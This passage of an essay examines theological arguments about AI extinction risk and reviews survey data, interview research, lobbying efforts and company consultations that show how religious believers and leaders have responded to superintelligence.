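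In that passage, Paul lists death and the sword among the things that can't separate people from God. This implies that believers may well face them, so he isn't promising survival. Baker similarly wrote that belief in resurrection, judgment and eternal life covers any fate people can bring on themselves. Christians can therefore hope even if humanity dies out, but this doesn't make extinction acceptable, any more than belief in eternal life makes murder acceptable.

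Some Christians have also refused to make survival the highest good. Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* (1962) objected to a secular writer who wanted "the preservation of the human race" to guide every discussion of nuclear war. It argued that for Christians the questions also include the sacredness of life and people's duty to see one another as God's creatures. During the Cold War, this could lead to the view that resisting tyranny was worth a terrible risk. Today, someone might say that gambling on superintelligence is better than letting a dictatorship build it first.

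Martyrs accept their own deaths, but the builders of a superintelligence would be risking everyone's. Baker made a related point when he wrote that readiness to suffer for love and justice is a calling for individuals and communities. A state can't "live or die sacrificially" because it has a duty to protect people who never accepted that calling.

Hope can also be a reason to act. The priest at Durham imagines the saints, theology and music that a long future might bring, and thinks love for the people who would live then could persuade Christians to make sacrifices now. Delio's hope led her to tell the Council on Foreign Relations audience that technology is developing faster than people can cope with and "really does need to slow down". She suggested that policymakers borrow contemplative practices from religion, so that they pause to consider who might be left out before they decide.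 Neither Delio nor Herzfeld said much about extinction in the webinar, although Herzfeld observed that people could use technology to destroy themselves and one another. A slower pace would at least give people more time to find out whether superintelligence is safe.

The table sets out what each argument supports and the belief it needs to get there.

| Argument | Policy it supports | What it depends on |
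|---|---|---|
| Image of God and stewardship | A ban until people can control superintelligence, then regulation | Nobody can control it yet |
| Idolatry | A permanent ban | Building a godlike machine is wrong in itself, not only worshipping it |
| Pride | A ban while control is in doubt | Its makers are overestimating their mastery |
| The soul | No special concern | A machine without understanding can't be dangerously capable, which chess programs and cyber attacks contradict |
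| Providence | No special concern about strict extinction, but possibly a ban, pause or regulation to prevent lesser catastrophes | God has promised that some people will survive |
| Hope and fear | No policy by itself, though Delio's version favours a slowdown | People use the extra time to judge well |

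## What believers think and what the statements have changed

Theologians have reasons both to fear extinction from AI and to dismiss it, but most churchgoers have probably never heard those reasons. Recent surveys of American Christians have mostly been about AI in sermons and Bible study, though a few touch on extinction or superintelligence.

### Surveys about extinction and superintelligence

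In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of American adults agreed that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, nearly three times as many as disagreed. Business Insider reported that evangelicals and Trump voters were the most concerned. Seventy percent of 2020 Trump voters saw a risk to civilisation, compared with 60 percent of Biden voters. Most white evangelicals vote Republican, so the reported figures don't show whether faith or politics explains the greater concern.

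The worry was still widespread three years later. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, September 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity.

In a Grey Matter Research survey, according to Outreach Magazine, 55 percent of evangelicals believed that AI would eventually become smarter than humans. "Smarter" is a looser standard than superintelligence, which would mean outperforming everyone at nearly everything, but the result suggests that the argument from the soul has not convinced most evangelicals that machines can never surpass people. It doesn't show that they want a ban. Only 22 percent of evangelicals had formed strong opinions about how people use AI today, and evangelicals have probably thought even less about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

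### Surveys about AI and faith

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on churchgoers. Lifeway surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. The online survey ran from 2 to 7 September 2025, about six weeks before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its call for a prohibition. Sixty-one percent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", 28 percent disagreed and the rest weren't sure. Respondents split almost evenly on whether they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, and on whether a pastor could use AI to help prepare sermons.

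None of these questions is about extinction. A churchgoer might worry that chatbots will misinterpret the Bible and still think of killer superintelligence as science fiction. Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* reports that 83 percent of practising Christians and 74 percent of all adults share the pastors' concern. The figures come from Barna, a Christian research company.

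Christians can be worried about AI and still trust it. In another Barna study, 48 percent of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily. Far fewer people seem to use it that way. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 1,011 adults in August 2026. Eleven percent of AI users, or 6 percent of all adults, had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and nearly seven in ten users said they never would. A retired audiologist near Dallas who had used AI for religious study asked it to explain various Christian views of the end times, and he checks its answers against the Bible.

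### Whether believers worry more than other people

In a January 2024 American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults, practising Christians were more sceptical of AI than the American public as a whole, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024). But they differ from other Americans in age, sex, education and politics, any of which might explain the gap.

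In Lifeway's survey, 67 percent of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55 percent of those without. Concern also differed by education, at 67 percent among churchgoers with some college education and 56 percent among those with a bachelor's degree. Lifeway compared each trait separately, so differences in education could explain part of the evangelical gap. The survey didn't include people who don't attend church.

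Sex and politics also complicate the comparison. The Washington Stand, citing the Pew Research Center, reports that 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men think AI is moving too fast, and American women are on average more religious than men. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites research that links political conservatism with distrust of AI.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. It uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate the link between religiousness and opinion while holding constant age, gender, political orientation and how often people used generative AI, but not education. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating and banning the systems in the study. Among AI researchers, however, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage these systems.

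The systems in question had subjective experience, meaning they could feel things. A believer might want to ban them because he thinks only God should create minds, without expecting them to hurt anybody. The study therefore can't show that religious people worry more about extinction.

"Believers" may also be too broad a category. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) studied students' attitudes to AI managing employees. Among Muslims and Buddhists, the more religious students were more anxious about it, while among Christians they were, if anything, slightly less anxious. This evidence does not show whether believers fear extinction from AI more than non-believers of the same age, education and politics.

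### The interview study

Surveys give people a few fixed answers, whereas Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed religious people for nearly two hours on average. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), published in *Time* in December 2025, reported that she had interviewed 40 faith leaders. But the study itself, *Good Faith Design* (Lutz, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), describes interviews with 48 people from 11 faiths, fewer than a third of whom are listed as clergy, monks or chaplains. The others include professors, policy analysts, technology workers and venture capitalists.

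Lutz did the research as an intern at Microsoft Research. She found 22 of the participants through professional and faith groups the team had access to, and another 20 by writing to strangers. People recruited this way are likely to be unusually interested in technology, so the study is better evidence of how such people reason than of how common their opinions are. The team also acknowledges that its members generally view religion positively.

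The participants' main complaint about AI was the speed of its development. An imam who works as a mental health counsellor described the industry's attitude as "because we can, we should, and we should faster than the other guy". He said that religious people take time to consult scholars and reflect, and that this is partly why they are left out of decisions about AI. Participants from Eastern traditions were more optimistic about technology, but they too thought it was moving too fast for religious communities.

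Thirty-one participants brought up idolatry, and 17 linked it to the Tower of Babel. Some rejected the belief that superintelligence is desirable or even possible. The researchers do not mention extinction in their findings. Chow is therefore fair in reporting widespread concern about "AI accelerationism", the push to develop AI as fast as possible, but it would be a mistake to count these 48 people as supporters of a prohibition.

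They also had little trust in the companies. Many suggested putting religious leaders on ethics committees, but feared this would become another superficial corporate promise. They had more hope for regulation. One Christian policy analyst expected no change until companies "are restrained by law".

### What the White House said and did

In autumn 2025 the White House was unreceptive to talk of extinction. Transformer reported in October that Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. A week before FLI launched its call for a prohibition, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" because one of its executives had warned about AI's risks. Moore and Rodriguez had sent their letter to President Trump five months earlier, but it had not changed what his advisers said in public.

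The administration shifted slightly on 29 September 2026, when Trump, who had recently called fears about AI a hoax, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. FLI's religious signatories had asked for companies to be stopped from building superintelligence, which those terms would not do.

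Pope Leo had publicly contradicted Trump the day before the accord, but six companies and the White House are very unlikely to have negotiated it overnight in response. The attack on Hugging Face and the companies' own calls for a slower pace explain the timing better. Religious pressure may have made an agreement more attractive to Trump, who has many evangelical supporters, but that is a guess.

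### The fight over state AI laws

Religious groups lobbied more on a different question, whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, the National Association of Evangelicals opposed a ten-year block on state regulation. That November, 43 faith leaders urged Congress not to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Republican leaders twice failed to get such a measure into bills that Congress had to pass, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*.

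The letters and the defeats are well documented, but the link between them is not. Chow reports that members of the Faith Family Technology Network, a weekly meeting of religious leaders, technologists and policy writers, drafted and circulated letters from faith leaders. They also talked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast, which had campaigned against the block. This is evidence of organised lobbying, which may have helped, but Chow doesn't name a legislator who changed their vote because of it.

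Legislators also had other reasons to refuse. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) polled voters on the issue three times in 2025 and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. The institute isn't neutral, since one of its directors, Michael Toscano, helps run the network. Still, if its polls are even roughly right, the clergy were asking politicians to do something already popular. The victory was incomplete, because Trump responded with an executive order telling his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress.

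The strongest claim of influence concerns Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companion chatbots, which was meant to protect children. Chow reports that a working group from the network shaped its final text. If so, this is a more specific effect than anything religious advocates can claim in the fight over state laws. Chow quotes the network's leaders but not Hawley or his staff, so the claim needs confirmation from the senator's side. The bill would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

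None of these accounts identifies a law, hearing or company decision that cites a religious statement on superintelligence. Even Miotti did not mention the religious signatories of FLI's statement when arguing for the British bill.

### What companies have done

Companies have become more willing to consult religious people. Anthropic held a series of meetings with religious leaders in 2026 about how AI models could draw on many wisdom traditions, according to Deseret News (2026). *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a roundtable with Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders to look for universal ethical standards. Microsoft, which hosted Lutz's research, suggests that its red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, could benefit from religious advice.

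These meetings show that companies want religious advice on how their models should behave, but not that anyone has delayed or abandoned a model because of it. A company could adopt every suggestion about prayer, scripture and modest dress and still train the most powerful system it can. Companies can also try to influence religious institutions, as Anthropic reportedly did in trying to change the Vatican's views on AI consciousness.

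### How much religious leaders matter

Religious leaders have a large potential audience. White evangelicals are roughly a quarter of American voters, according to Chow, and Catholics are more than 20 percent of adults, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *AI vs. Faith* (2025). In a Pew survey of 1,391 people who attend services at least monthly, two thirds had recently heard their clergy speak about at least one political or social issue (Alper, *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?*, 2026).

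Clergy can also speak to people in both parties. In the same survey, 19 percent of regular attenders thought their clergy were mostly Republicans and 8 percent thought they were mostly Democrats, while most said their clergy were mixed or that they didn't know. A warning from someone who doesn't seem partisan may be harder to dismiss. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, are guided by their faith and that religious leaders have "a real impact" on them. MacKenzie has an interest in believing this because his group hosts the letter from the 43 faith leaders, but he also works with Congress in his job.

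The evidence on trust is weaker. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in six states, and found that voters agreed more strongly with Pope Leo's statement that AI must be designed for the human good than with Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be one of the best things people have ever produced. Hardly anyone would object to Leo's statement, whoever made it, so the result is weak evidence that voters trust him. NPR's pollster found that people are more likely to take advice from friends and family than from religious leaders.

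Religious leaders have arguably changed little. They have not got what they asked for, since companies are still free to build superintelligence and the federal government's main response is a voluntary accord. The clearest signs of religious influence are on children's safety and state laws, where believers had many allies and the harm was easy to explain. It may be too early to expect results, because some of the largest churches have barely begun. The US bishops set up a task force on AI only in September 2026, and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held its summit on the subject that August, according to Mint.

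A large audience also doesn't help much if clergy rarely mention the subject. Half of regular Catholic attenders in Pew's survey had recently heard their clergy talk about abortion, on which the Church has campaigned for decades. Only 15 percent of all regular attenders had heard their clergy talk about the need to protect the environment, although popes and many denominations have published a great deal on it. AI was not among the seven topics Pew asked about.
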